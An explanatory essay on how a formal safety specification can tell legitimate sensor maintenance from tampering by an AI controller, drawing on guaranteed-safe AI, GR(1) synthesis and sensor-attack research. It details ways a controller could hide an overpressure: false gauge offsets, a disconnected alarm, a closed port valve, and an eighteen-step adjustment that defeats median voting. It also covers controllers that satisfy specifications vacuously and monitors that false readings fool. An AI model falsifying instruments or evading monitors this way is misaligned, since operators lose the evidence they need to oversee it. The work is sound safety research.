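# Telling legitimate instrument maintenance apart from tampering in a formal specification

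## What does a safety specification say about instruments?

A safety specification for an AI system is a formal statement of which outcomes or behaviours are acceptable. When the system runs a physical process, people use instruments such as gauges, cameras and flow meters to check that it meets the specification. The system can often control those instruments as well. A controller in a chemical plant may have commands to flush a sensor, correct its output or switch to a spare, which the plant needs because instruments foul, drift and break. The controller can use the same commands to make a dangerous process look safe. Distinguishing instrument maintenance from tampering precisely enough for a machine to check is a problem in formal specification that draws on control engineering, measurement science and AI safety research.

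### The three parts of guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave a common name and structure to several lines of research that aim to prove safety. Testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. The paper's example is ChatGPT, whose safeguards users bypassed within a day of its release, after months of evaluation. The paper defines a guaranteed-safe system as one that has a quantitative guarantee resting on three components.

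The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions change the world. Engineers can write it by hand, as they do for aircraft controllers, or a machine can learn it from data. Where nobody can justify a single probability for an event, the model may use a set of probability distributions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes such models as still challenging to construct, and *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that can be formally analyzed from the start.

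The safety specification uses the vocabulary of the world model. It can set a limit on a quantity, bound the probability of an accident, or compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, no specification, to level 7, a complete encoding of everything humans might want in every context. A pressure limit is a hand-written rule for one tractable property, which puts it at level 3.

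The *verifier* is the procedure that checks a proof or certificate that the system meets the specification within the world model. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on all three components. Its *Funded projects* describes a proof certificate as an efficiently checkable argument that a controller, combined with a world model, satisfies its specification. A program of a few hundred lines can check the argument, though finding it may take enormous effort.

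The guarantee holds only relative to the model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe over *n* steps is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. For ε = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, this lower bound is about 37%.

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and ends in 2027. In late 2025, still under Dalrymple, it dropped its plan to fund specialised AI models and turned to building tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models were improving faster than expected. The new director, Ammann, wrote in the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million had been redirected to the tools and that cybersecurity would be their first application. Ammann also judged that timely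 international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" had become less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency has also dropped a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications, in which software acts on machinery, though Ammann still lists industrial process control as a possible later application.

### States and readings

Suppose, for example, that the pressure in a vessel must never exceed 10.0 bar, roughly ten times atmospheric pressure. The *state* is what is true in the world model, whether or not anyone measures it. The most important part of the state here is the pressure, *p*. The *reading*, *r*, is the pressure the gauge shows. A specification over states would apply the 10.0 bar limit to *p*, while a specification over readings would apply it to *r*.

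In a well-maintained plant, the requirement on pressure and the requirement on readings hold or fail together, so it is easy to write one and mean the other. But a gauge with its needle stuck at 8 satisfies the requirement on readings whatever the pressure in the vessel. Dalrymple and colleagues warn in general terms that a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for what people care about, may track the real thing reliably in normal conditions but stop tracking it once a capable system optimises for the proxy. A gauge reading is a proxy for pressure, and a controller with access to the gauge can lower the reading either by lowering the pressure or by interfering with the gauge.

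Control engineers have long written their requirements over states. David Parnas and Jan Madey proposed the four-variable model for software that controls equipment. In this model, the system requirements relate monitored physical quantities to controlled ones. Patcas, Lawford and Maibaum (2013), in *From System Requirements to Software Requirements in the Four-Variable Model*, give the pressure and temperature inside a nuclear reactor as examples of monitored quantities. Separate relations describe the hardware that turns those quantities into software inputs and the hardware that turns software outputs into action. Patcas and colleagues explain that the requirements and the two hardware interfaces together bound what the software must do. A pressure gauge belongs to the input interface, and the system requirements do not mention it.

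Guaranteed-safe AI takes over this separation. Without a world model, Dalrymple and colleagues argue, one can verify only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs. A world model makes it possible to verify outcomes. Their formal definition starts from a set of actions, a set of world states and a set of observations:

- A *policy*, the rule by which the AI system acts, takes the history of past observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action.
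- A world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over pairs, each pair consisting of an observation and a new state.
- A safety specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of policy and world model, and the verifier computes or estimates that number.

The specification can refer freely to the state because the world model contains it. But the policy receives only observations, which for the vessel are gauge readings.

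An instrument's *channel* is the set of probabilities with which it gives each reading in each state. A sound pressure gauge, for example, might show a value within 0.1 bar of the true pressure 99 times in 100. The gauge is a physical object, so a detailed world model will also include its condition in the state, such as the dirt in its port, its zero setting, and the position of the valve that joins it to the vessel. The channel from pressure to reading depends on this condition and changes when the condition changes.

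The overseer applies a *reading rule*, a fixed rule for turning a reading into a claim about the state. For the vessel, the rule is to take the number on the gauge as the pressure. The claim determines a *verdict*: "safe" if the claimed pressure is at or below 10.0, and "unsafe", with an alarm, if it is above. Because the reading rule stays the same when the channel changes, a change in the channel can make a correct verdict wrong, and another change can make it correct again.

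### How a proof about states comes to depend on readings

A specification over states still depends on the gauge, first because the controller acts on the gauge's reading. Suppose the proof that the pressure *p* stays at or below 10.0 bar assumes that the gauge is always within 0.1 bar of the pressure. The controller keeps the reading at or below 9.9, so the pressure is at most 9.9 + 0.1 = 10.0. If someone subtracts 0.6 from the output of a sound gauge, the controller still keeps the reading at or below 9.9, but the pressure can climb to 10.6. The proof is still logically valid, but its premise about the gauge is now false. The verifier can account for a policy that shifts the gauge if the world model includes the command for doing so, but it cannot represent the problem if the model has the gauge's accuracy built in.

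The proof's starting point also comes from measurement. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not be enough for safety, because people must infer the initial conditions from data and observations. Safety engineers also worry about whether the model matches the plant. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) tests the quality of formal evidence by whether the verified model corresponds to the implemented system, among other criteria, and *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) lists this correspondence among the things any proof depends on. For a pressure vessel, establishing it means taking readings and comparing them with the model's predictions.

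Dalrymple and colleagues suggest continuing the comparison after deployment by monitoring the running system for signs that the world model is inaccurate. If such signs appear, a simpler, trusted backup controller should take over, because just switching off the main one can be dangerous, as it would be in a moving car. Ammann also lists run-time monitoring among the capabilities the ARIA programme wants, and describes it as checking whether incoming observations are consistent with the mathematical model of the environment. In the neighbouring field of software agents built on language models, the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 38 studies and found run-time monitoring to be the only approach with demonstrated use in production, though its guarantees reach only one or a few steps ahead. Because this sort of monitor relies only on observations, false readings that agree with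 the model will not trigger it.

A specification that requires only that "*p* stays at or below 10.0" therefore has a gap. A controller could hold the vessel at 8 bar, disconnect the alarm, and still satisfy the specification. The operators would then have lost their means of finding out whether the world model was wrong. To protect that evidence, the specification needs a clause about the instruments, and the obvious one is that the system must not tamper with them.

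That clause needs a definition of tampering. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss tampering as a hardware problem. They describe sensors and chips that would erase their secret keys when tampered with, and that would come with proofs that they reveal tampering. They sketch a formal definition of harm but don't offer one for tampering.

### Maintenance and tampering

IEC's *maintenance* (2015), an entry in the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines the word by its aim: maintenance is whatever technical or managerial work is "intended to" keep an item fit for its task or make it fit again. For a measuring instrument this takes four main forms:

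- *Cleaning* removes dirt, scale or deposits that stand between the instrument and the thing it measures.
- *Recalibrating*, in everyday usage, means comparing the instrument with a known value and correcting its output where the two disagree. Measurement science has separate names for the comparison (calibration) and the correction (adjustment).
- *Repairing* mends or exchanges a broken part, such as a cracked seal or a loose wire.
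- *Replacing* takes the whole instrument out and puts another in its place.

All four can change the readings, often on purpose. If a gauge has been reading 0.6 bar too high, a successful repair lowers the reading by 0.6 bar without changing the pressure in the vessel.

For now, tampering can mean changing an instrument or its surroundings so that the evidence is corrupted. This is a placeholder, since "corrupted" needs defining as much as "tampering" does. The AI controller in the running example has commands to clean, adjust, repair and replace the gauge. It can also do three things that most people would readily call tampering. It can add a false offset, so that the gauge shows less than the pressure it senses. It can disconnect the alarm, which leaves every reading correct but keeps the verdict from reaching anyone. Or it can change the conditions at the gauge's port, for instance by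 closing a valve so that the gauge samples gas trapped in a short length of pipe instead of the vessel. An inspector who took that gauge to a workshop would find nothing wrong with it. A definition that covered only the inside of the instrument would miss both the valve and the alarm wire.

### Two worlds and one command

The hard case is a command that corrects the gauge in one situation and makes it wrong in another. Suppose the gauge shows 10.3 bar and the alarm sounds. This could have happened in at least two ways. In world 1, the pressure is 9.7 bar, and dirt in the gauge adds 0.6 to its reading. In world 2, the pressure is 10.3 bar and the gauge is sound. In both worlds, the controller issues the same command, to subtract 0.6 from the gauge's output.

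| | Pressure | Gauge | Before the command | After the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 9.7 bar | Fouled, shows 0.6 too much | Reads 10.3, verdict "unsafe" (wrong) | Reads 9.7, verdict "safe" (right) |
| World 2 | 10.3 bar | Sound | Reads 10.3, verdict "unsafe" (right) | Reads 9.7, verdict "safe" (wrong) |

In both worlds, an operator in the control room sees a reading of 10.3 with an alarm, then a command, then a reading of 9.7 with no alarm. In world 1 the controller has corrected a faulty instrument, while in world 2 it has hidden an overpressure. A useful specification should permit the command in world 1 and forbid it in world 2, but the command and the readings alone are not enough to distinguish the two cases.

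A solution has to meet two demands. The first is that it may not appeal to intent, meaning what the designers wanted the gauge for or what they would have approved if asked. The world model has variables for pressure, offsets, valves and commands but none for the designers' intent, so the verifier could not compute such a condition. A clause that allowed only "intended" changes to the gauge would also bring back into the specification the gap between what people specify and what they intend, which Dalrymple and colleagues name as one of the central difficulties of AI safety. The IEC definition fails this demand because it depends on what the maintenance actions are intended to achieve.

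The other demand is that the solution use no informal notion of truth. Before a verifier can use the claim that the command makes the gauge's reading true in world 1 and false in world 2, somebody has to express it in the language of the model. The obvious way is to require that the reading stay within 0.1 bar of the variable *p*. This requirement is exact inside the model, but in the plant nobody has direct access to *p*, and people can learn about it only from this gauge or from another instrument with its own channel. It is not clear whether a definition that uses *p* has eliminated the informal notion of truth or has moved it into the assumption that *p* stands for the pressure in the actual vessel.

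## Why not ban contact with the sensors, or assume that they work?

The simplest clause forbids the controller to touch the instruments. It looks easy to enforce, since the designers can delete the maintenance commands. Without those commands, the controller cannot hide the overpressure in world 2. But it also cannot correct the fouled gauge in world 1, so it has to respond to a false alarm by lowering a pressure that was never too high. That wastes production but endangers nobody, though a gauge that reads too low is more serious.

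### The cost of leaving a gauge alone

Suppose the pressure limit is 10.0 bar and the safety proof allows the gauge to be wrong by up to 0.3 bar, so the controller keeps the reading at or below 9.7. The gauge is exact when installed but may drift by up to 0.1 bar a month in either direction. After *t* months, a reading of 9.7 means the pressure could be as high as 9.7 + 0.1*t*. This bound reaches 10.0 at three months. After that, the pressure may exceed the limit even when the gauge reads 9.7.

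The controller could compensate by lowering its ceiling to 10.0 − 0.1*t*, or 8.8 bar after a year. But most processes also need a minimum pressure. If this one needs 9.0 bar, the reading must be at least 9.0 + 0.1*t* to show that the pressure is high enough. The two limits meet at five months, and after that no reading can show that the pressure is in the working range.

A plant could apply the ban only to the controller and leave maintenance to human technicians. This is reasonable where technicians visit often, but the proof then depends on their visits, and the controller can affect whether a visit succeeds. To recalibrate the gauge, a technician may need the controller to close the valve between the gauge and the vessel, but the controller could also tamper by closing that valve at the wrong moment.

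"Touching" is also hard to define. If it covers only commands addressed to the gauge, the ban doesn't apply to the valve. If it covers everything that changes the gauge's condition, the ban applies to most of the plant's ordinary work, because the process heats the gauge, compressors shake it, and dust from moving material settles in its port. *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (Maoz and Ringert, 2016) describes this kind of effect on a small robot with sensors for stations, obstacles and cargo. One version of the forklift paused for two seconds after each action, while another ran its control cycle about every 50 milliseconds. The pausing version got more reliable readings because it measured at rest, so a ban on everything that degrades a reading would have stopped the forklift from driving.

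A threshold does not help much. A rule that no single action may shift the gauge by more than 0.05 bar allows for vibration, but it forbids the 0.6 bar correction needed in world 1. It also permits twelve shifts of 0.05 bar in a row, which add up to the false offset in world 2.

### "If the sensors work, the system is safe"

The other simple specification keeps the maintenance commands and requires the pressure to stay at or below 10.0 bar if the sensors work. An "if A then B" requirement fails only when A is true and B is false, so a controller can meet it by making A false, whatever happens to B. Logicians call this *vacuous satisfaction*. Here the controller can put a false offset on the gauge, so that the sensors no longer work, and then let the pressure rise to 10.6 bar without violating the specification.

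Researchers know this problem well from *reactive synthesis*, the automatic construction of a controller from a logical specification. Synthesis treats control as an endless game in which, at each step, the environment chooses the inputs, such as sensor readings, and the system chooses the outputs, such as valve commands. The specification lists *assumptions* about the environment and *guarantees* that the system must satisfy. A specification is *realizable* if the system has a strategy that satisfies the guarantees against every environment that meets the assumptions.

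For specifications in full linear temporal logic, the usual language for such requirements, synthesis can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Many tools therefore use a fragment called GR(1), short for Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, which has a polynomial algorithm. Its assumptions and guarantees can concern the initial state, every step (*safety*), or things that must happen again and again without end (*liveness*). The liveness part has this form:

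> If A₁, …, Aₘ each hold infinitely often, then G₁, …, Gₙ each hold infinitely often.

The algorithm looks for any strategy that makes the whole sentence true, and making one of the A's false is a way to do that. This happened with Maoz and Ringert's forklift. An early specification assumed that the station sensor's reading would not change while the forklift stood still, and that the forklift would eventually leave a station if it drove forward. The synthesized controller drove forward at a station and, if the sensor still reported the station one step later, stopped for good. Standing still kept the reading from changing, so the forklift could never count as having left. The second assumption was then false, and the controller no longer had to deliver any cargo.

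Maoz and Ringert found the cause by having their tool label each transition with the reason for including it. That worked for a controller with 80 states, but the later ones, with around 3,000, were too large to inspect by hand.

The forklift also went wrong when its sensors failed for reasons unrelated to the controller. Once, the station sensor reported a station that was not there, and the forklift stopped to drop its cargo. The next reading showed no station, which broke the assumption that the reading would not change while the forklift stood still. The forklift then went into an endless loop of stopping. Another time, flickering distance readings broke the assumption that there would be at most two low obstacles between stations, and the forklift drove on and no longer stopped for obstacles. A conditional specification places no requirement on the controller when the sensors are faulty.

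The kind of assumption that fails determines which requirements the controller may then ignore. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier et al., 2026) explains the strict form of GR(1) that the synthesis tool slugs uses. The system must keep its safety guarantees for as long as the environment has kept its initial and safety assumptions, even if a liveness assumption fails later. If the specification assumes that the gauge is *always* sound, a single false offset breaks a safety assumption and frees the controller from the pressure limit from then on. If it assumes only that the gauge is sound *infinitely often*, the pressure limit always applies, and the controller needs a way to respect it while the gauge is unsound, for instance by venting the vessel first. Wrecking the gauge would then free the controller only from recurring goals, such as finishing another batch.

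One could also allow only assumptions that the controller cannot break. In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) require that an assumption constrain only the environment, so some environment must be able to satisfy it whatever the system does. Conner and colleagues build a related check into their software for robot controllers. It replaces the system's guarantees with one that is impossible to meet. If the system can still win, it must be breaking the assumptions.

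These checks are useful as warnings, but a specification with maintenance commands will usually fail them, because the command that corrects a gauge can also falsify it. Removing the command would restore the ban on all contact with the sensors. The alternative is to keep the command and restrict which strategies may use it.

### Strategies that leave the environment a way to comply

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) proposed such a restriction. Its example is a maze with two rows of three cells, connected only through the middle column. A robot has to visit the lower right and upper left corners infinitely often, and the specification assumes that a moving obstacle visits the lower left and upper right corners infinitely often. Each can move one cell at a time, and neither can enter an occupied cell.

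In a sensible strategy, the robot waits for the obstacle to clear the middle column, crosses, and later lets the obstacle back. In the strategy that slugs produced, if the obstacle went up first, the robot instead moved into the lower left corner and stayed there forever, so that the obstacle could never return to one of its goals. If the obstacle didn't move at the start, the robot stayed in the middle column. Both moves make the assumption false, so the robot wins without repeatedly visiting its own two corners.

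Majumdar and colleagues add a second requirement, *non-conflictingness*. After every finite history that the strategy allows, the environment must still have some continuation that meets all its liveness assumptions. Parking forever in the obstacle's corner violates this requirement, but blocking the corner for a few steps does not.

Non-conflictingness is a property of a controller's whole strategy, not of single runs. Suppose a gauge fouls and no technician ever asks to clean it. A controller that would have closed the valve on request and one that would have refused then produce identical runs, yet only the first left the environment a way to comply. Majumdar and colleagues show this with a small graph in which a required state stays reachable from everywhere, although one possible run circles forever without reaching it. The full graph passes the test, but a graph containing only that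 run fails, so no rewriting of the GR(1) goals can express the requirement. A verifier therefore has to examine the strategy rather than only a log of what happened in the plant.

The new algorithm requires moderately more computation. It nests four fixed-point computations where the standard one nests three, but its symbolic version, which handles sets of states together, has the same quadratic bound in the number of states. In the maze experiments it was roughly ten times slower. For a maze with 20 rows and 20 goals per player, the standard algorithm took 21 seconds and returned a strategy with 64 states, while the new one took 201 seconds and returned a strategy with 5,799 states. But the small strategy won by blocking the obstacle, as did every strategy that the standard algorithm found for the original mazes. When the researchers made blocking impossible by letting the obstacle jump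 over the robot, the standard algorithm also needed 3,926 states, so much of the difference in size comes from doing the task properly.

### "The gauge is sound infinitely often"

For the pressure vessel, the liveness assumption would be that the gauge is sound infinitely often, and the controller's strategy would have to be non-conflicting. A controller that takes the gauge offline for six hours to clean it passes, because the gauge can be sound again afterwards. A controller fails if it destroys the gauge and every spare, or if it restores a false offset whenever somebody removes it, before the gauge can give a sound reading. This specification is better than either simple one because it permits a real repair and forbids some sabotage.

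Assuming that the gauge is sound infinitely often also permits a good deal of tampering. A controller could falsify the gauge for 23 hours of every day and restore it for one. The assumption would still hold, but the operators would have a false reading nearly all the time. Requiring a sound gauge at least once every hour would shorten the false periods without ruling them out, and an overpressure can begin and end within an hour.

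The word "able" leaves a second gap. If technicians could remove a false offset at any time, the environment is still able to return the gauge to a sound state, so a controller that applies the offset once and leaves it there meets the requirement. In world 2, however, the offset silences the alarm, so the technicians have no reason to look. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their requirement, which presupposes a "maximally flexible" environment. If the obstacle had to go back and recharge its battery before moving on to its next goal, their robot would prevent it from doing so, because the model does not include the battery. Similarly, a strategy might leave open a repair that is possible in the world model but that no maintenance crew could carry out.

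The predicate "sound" also remains undefined. If it means that the reading is within 0.1 bar of the current pressure, a needle stuck at 8 counts as sound whenever the pressure passes through 8 bar. If the pressure keeps returning to 8 bar, the stuck gauge is sound infinitely often. A better definition would have to cover the whole channel rather than a single reading, perhaps in terms of the information the readings carry or checks against a reference standard.

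### Changing the assumption when it fails

A specification's assumptions can turn out to be false during operation. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, using a *shield*, a run-time filter that replaces any action that would violate the specification. In one test, a mine pump had to run when the water was high and stay off when there was methane, since pumping could set off an explosion. The original specification assumed that high water and methane never occur together. When they did, the two guarantees contradicted each other. The system detected the broken assumption, weakened the specification so that the pump need not run when there was methane, and built a new shield. A learning agent with the adaptive shield met the repaired requirements in every evaluation.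 With a fixed shield that enforced both original guarantees, the agent succeeded throughout training but failed every evaluation once the assumption broke.

Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, looked for repairs that give up as little as possible, since dropping every assumption and guarantee is always a trivial repair. In one of their five case studies, an arbiter grants two devices access to a shared bus, and its specification assumed that the bus is always active. After the bus went inactive, an earlier method had deleted both that assumption and the guarantee that neither device gets access to an inactive bus. The researchers point out that weakening "always active" to "infinitely often active" is enough and keeps all the guarantees. Weakening "the gauge is always sound" in the same way allows for maintenance.

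The search is too slow to run during operation, and for the mine pump it went through more than 4,500 candidate specifications. Logic alone is also not always enough to choose between repairs. If one candidate keeps the rule about high water and another keeps the rule about methane, only someone who knows that methane explodes can say which matters more. When a gauge fails, the choice between keeping the pressure limit and the production target also depends on what people want from the plant. A definition of tampering was supposed to avoid this kind of appeal to intent.

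Neither repair procedure checks who caused the failure. In the 2026 paper, the formal record of a violation contains only the environment's variables, so it does not show what the controller did beforehand. This did no harm in the 2025 experiments, because the researchers had changed the environment to break the assumptions. But a controller that broke its own gauge could obtain the same relaxed specification as one whose gauge wore out, and a learning agent might learn that breaking the gauge is to its advantage.

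Krishna, Mallik and Suman (2026), in *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games*, combine adaptation with a ban on obstruction. In their example, a vacuum robot must clean every room, provided every door opens infinitely often. The robot could meet this specification without cleaning every room by standing beside a door so that it can never open. To prevent this, they allow only "graceful" strategies, which always leave the environment able to meet its assumptions. The robot estimates which doors will keep opening and switches to the strategy that cleans the most rooms through those doors. The convergence proof assumes that the set of doors that keep opening does not depend on which graceful strategy the robot uses. The equivalent assumption may not hold for gauge repairs, because technicians decide when to come partly based on readings that the controller influences.

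A finite history cannot settle whether something will happen infinitely often, because a door that has stayed shut for a year may still open tomorrow. Krishna and colleagues therefore compute a likelihood, which converges to the right answer if the time between openings has a fixed limit, even an unknown one. Their monitor at least receives the door's current state as an input, and the monitor in the mine pump study likewise receives high water and methane. A monitor does not receive a gauge's soundness as an input, so it would have to infer that from the readings.

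## Can the readings alone show what was done?

A monitor that has only the controller's commands and the gauge's readings gets the same record in world 1 and world 2: 10.3 bar, a command to subtract 0.6, then 9.7 bar. Any test based only on this record must therefore give the same answer, "permitted" or "forbidden", in both worlds. If the answer is "permitted", the controller may hide the overpressure in world 2, and if it is "forbidden", the controller has to leave the fouled gauge uncorrected in world 1.

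Randomizing the test does not help. If it permits the command with probability *a*, it is wrong with probability 1 − *a* in world 1 and *a* in world 2. These add up to 1, so the test is wrong at least half the time in at least one of the worlds. Waiting does not help either, as long as the two worlds keep changing in the same way. If the pressure later rises by 0.1 bar in both, both gauges show 9.8.

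More generally, a reading is a sum, *r* = *p* + *e*, where *p* is the pressure and *e* is the gauge's error. An adjustment changes *e* and a change in the process changes *p*, but the record contains only *r*. Any series of pressures *p*′ therefore fits the readings exactly if the errors are *e*′ = *r* − *p*′.

Control theorists have proved versions of this for whole plants. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, model each sensor's output as a term that depends on the state plus an attack term that can take any value. They show that no procedure can always recover the state if two different states, each combined with an attack that the model allows, can explain the same data. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, consider detection, where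 an attack is undetectable exactly when some normal operating condition would have produced the same output.

The same difficulty affects agents that learn from rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes a state's true reward from the reward the agent observes there. It pairs every possible world with a mirror image in which a state with a true reward of 0.9 has a true reward of 0.1 instead, and the corruption differs so that the agent observes the same reward. The agent therefore behaves identically in both worlds, and behaviour that does well in one does badly in the other. If any rewards and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case shortfall is at least half that of the worst agent. For example, a household robot that observes its highest reward while standing in the shower cannot tell whether the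 shower has short-circuited its sensor or the reward it observes for baking cakes is false.

In this framework, a state is corrupt exactly when its observed reward differs from its true reward, but the agent has no way to check whether a state meets this definition.

### Assumptions that break the tie

All these proofs let the error be almost anything. Restricting it can separate the two worlds, and there are several ways to do so:

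- **A limit on the size of the error.** If the gauge is never wrong by more than 0.1 bar, a reading of 10.3 means a pressure of at least 10.2, which excludes world 1. But it also excludes the fouling that made maintenance necessary. Everitt and colleagues considered a limit of this type and set it aside because all their motivating examples violate it.
- **Odds.** If fouling is 99 times as common as overpressure, subtracting 0.6 will usually be right. The odds hold only while overpressure stays rare, though, and a controller that can always subtract the excess has less reason to keep it rare.
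- **A trusted occasion.** Everitt and colleagues allow for "safe" states, such as a visit to the laboratory, where the designers have made sure that the signal is correct. For a gauge, a comparison with a fixed external standard could play this part.
- **A limit on how many sources are corrupt.** This is the assumption behind voting among several gauges.
- **Known physics.** The monitor may know how pressure in the vessel changes over time.

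The last of these is stronger than it may seem. Suppose that opening a vent removes a tenth of the vessel's pressure every minute. In world 2, after the false adjustment, the pressure is 10.3 bar and the gauge reads 9.7. Ten minutes of venting lower the pressure to 3.6 bar, and the gauge, still subtracting 0.6, reads 3.0. A sound gauge that started at 9.7 would read 3.4, so the monitor can catch the offset. But if the controller can readjust the gauge every minute, it can shrink the offset by a tenth each time, and the readings will exactly match those of a sound gauge.

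Pasqualetti and colleagues prove this for linear systems in general. Monitors that use a model of the plant's dynamics are much harder to evade than monitors that check each set of readings separately, because the false readings must be consistent with the physics at every instant. In the worst case, injecting secret test signals into the plant does not improve detection. In a linear system, the signal adds the same response to the readings with or without the attack, so it cancels out when the two are compared. Test signals do expose cruder attacks, such as replaying old sensor recordings.

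### Voting among several gauges

One remedy is to install more gauges. Suppose the vessel has 2*f* + 1 gauges and at most *f* are bad, meaning wrong by more than 0.1 bar. The overseer takes the median, which is the middle reading when all are sorted. At least *f* + 1 gauges are good, so the bad ones are too few to push the median above the highest good reading or below the lowest. The median is therefore within 0.1 bar of the true pressure, however wrong the bad readings are. With five gauges, this works even if any two fail.

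With only 2*f* gauges it can fail. If two gauges read 9.7 and two read 10.3, either pair could be the bad one. Fawzi and colleagues generalise this to sensors of different kinds. To correct *q* corrupted sensors, they require any two different states to produce different readings in more than 2*q* sensors over the period of observation. If only 2*q* sensors differ, an attacker could make one state look like the other by corrupting half of those sensors, or do the reverse by corrupting the other half. For almost all linear systems, the maximum number of corrupted sensors that can be corrected is the largest whole number below half the total.

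That limit applies to a procedure that must work for every state and every attack. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) gives additional conditions under which one can reconstruct the state exactly even when more than half the sensors are under attack.

Voting also suggests a maintenance rule under which the controller may adjust a gauge only to a value within 0.1 bar of the median of the others. With five gauges, this rule handles the original example correctly. The controller may subtract 0.6 from a fouled gauge that reads 10.3 while the other four read 9.7, but not from a gauge that reads 10.3 along with the other four because the pressure is 10.3.

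### Eighteen small adjustments

The rule fails when the controller makes many adjustments. Suppose the pressure stays at 10.3 bar and all five gauges, A to E, start out correct. The controller may lower A to 10.2, which is within 0.1 of the others' median of 10.3. It may then lower B to 10.2, because the median of the others is still 10.3. Gauges A, B, D and E now read 10.2, 10.2, 10.3 and 10.3. Their median is the average of the middle two readings, 10.25, so the controller may lower C to 10.2 as well. These three permitted adjustments move the median of all five gauges from 10.3 to 10.2.

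The controller next adjusts the two gauges that lag behind, D and E, and then A again. By alternating between these two sets of three, it can lower the median by 0.1 bar per round:

| Adjustments so far | A | B | C | D | E | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| 3 (A, B, C) | 10.2 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 10.2 |
| 6 (D, E, A) | 10.1 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
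| 9 (B, C, A) | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| 18 | 9.7 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.7 | 9.7 | 9.7 |

The alarm stops after nine adjustments. After eighteen, the median is 0.6 bar too low, the same error as in world 2, although every step passed its check. The gauges never differ by more than 0.2 bar, which is normal for instruments accurate to 0.1. Fawzi and colleagues' best decoder looks for the smallest set of corrupted sensors that would explain the data. With a tolerance of 0.1 bar, that set is empty here, because five sound gauges could give the final readings if the pressure were 9.7 bar.

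The guarantee for voting allows only two bad gauges, so it no longer applied after the sixth adjustment, when three gauges were wrong by 0.2 bar. The same eighteen commands would be good maintenance in a different plant. If all five gauges had fouled by 0.6 bar and the pressure were 9.7 bar, the readings would be the same at every step, and the controller would have repaired the whole group. So, as in the original pair of worlds, the readings can't show whether the controller repaired the gauges or tampered with them, even with a group of five.

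Letting the controller adjust only two of the five gauges would stop the creep, because the other three would hold the median in place. But someone else would then have to maintain those three.

### What the attack models let an attacker reach

Research on sensor attacks usually ensures that the premise holds by limiting the attacker's access to sensors. Fawzi and colleagues let the attacker choose any false values but assume that the set of corrupted sensors is limited in size and fixed. They consider this realistic when taking over another sensor is slow compared with estimating the state. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) likewise limits only the number of sensors and actuators under attack, and gives a similar reason. A maintenance controller does not have to take over any sensors, because the plant has given it commands for all of them. Pasqualetti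 and colleagues note that, for the same reason, authentication and access control do not defend against authorised insiders.

*SoK*, a review by Yan, Shin and colleagues of attacks that use sound, light or radio waves to disturb a sensor's circuits, assumes that the attacker cannot tamper with the sensor itself. It also excludes changes to the quantity being measured. If someone points a hairdryer at a temperature sensor, they reason, the sensor still correctly reports the temperature around it. This exclusion is sensible for people who design sensors, but it leaves out the closed valve at the gauge's port, where a perfect gauge correctly reports the pressure of trapped gas.

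*A Formal Approach to Physics-Based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lanotte, Merro and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to a formal specification of tampering. It describes plants and attackers in one language and classifies attacks by which devices the attacker can reach and when. One of its attacks, which subtracts 4 degrees from a temperature reading, closely resembles the false offset. This attack does no harm if it lasts up to eight time steps, but if it lasts nine, it can delay the cooling by one step and make the system unsafe without setting off an alarm.

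The language marks malicious actions with special symbols for spying on a sensor, dropping a command and forging a value, and a system is "honest" if its program contains none of them. The person who writes the model therefore decides in advance what counts as tampering. Maintenance takes place outside the model. Lanotte and colleagues explain in a footnote that someone updates the fixed data about the plant, including each sensor's maximum error, perhaps every six months to allow for drift. An attack that changes nothing observable counts as tolerated. This definition can be used to check whether a plant withstands a known attacker, but not to classify a command that could be an attack or a repair depending on the circumstances.

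### The delusion box

In the extreme case, the system controls everything it observes. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) models this with a *delusion box*, a device between the agent and the rest of the environment. At each step, the agent supplies a program, and the box applies it to the environment's observation before the agent receives it. The initial program leaves every observation unchanged.

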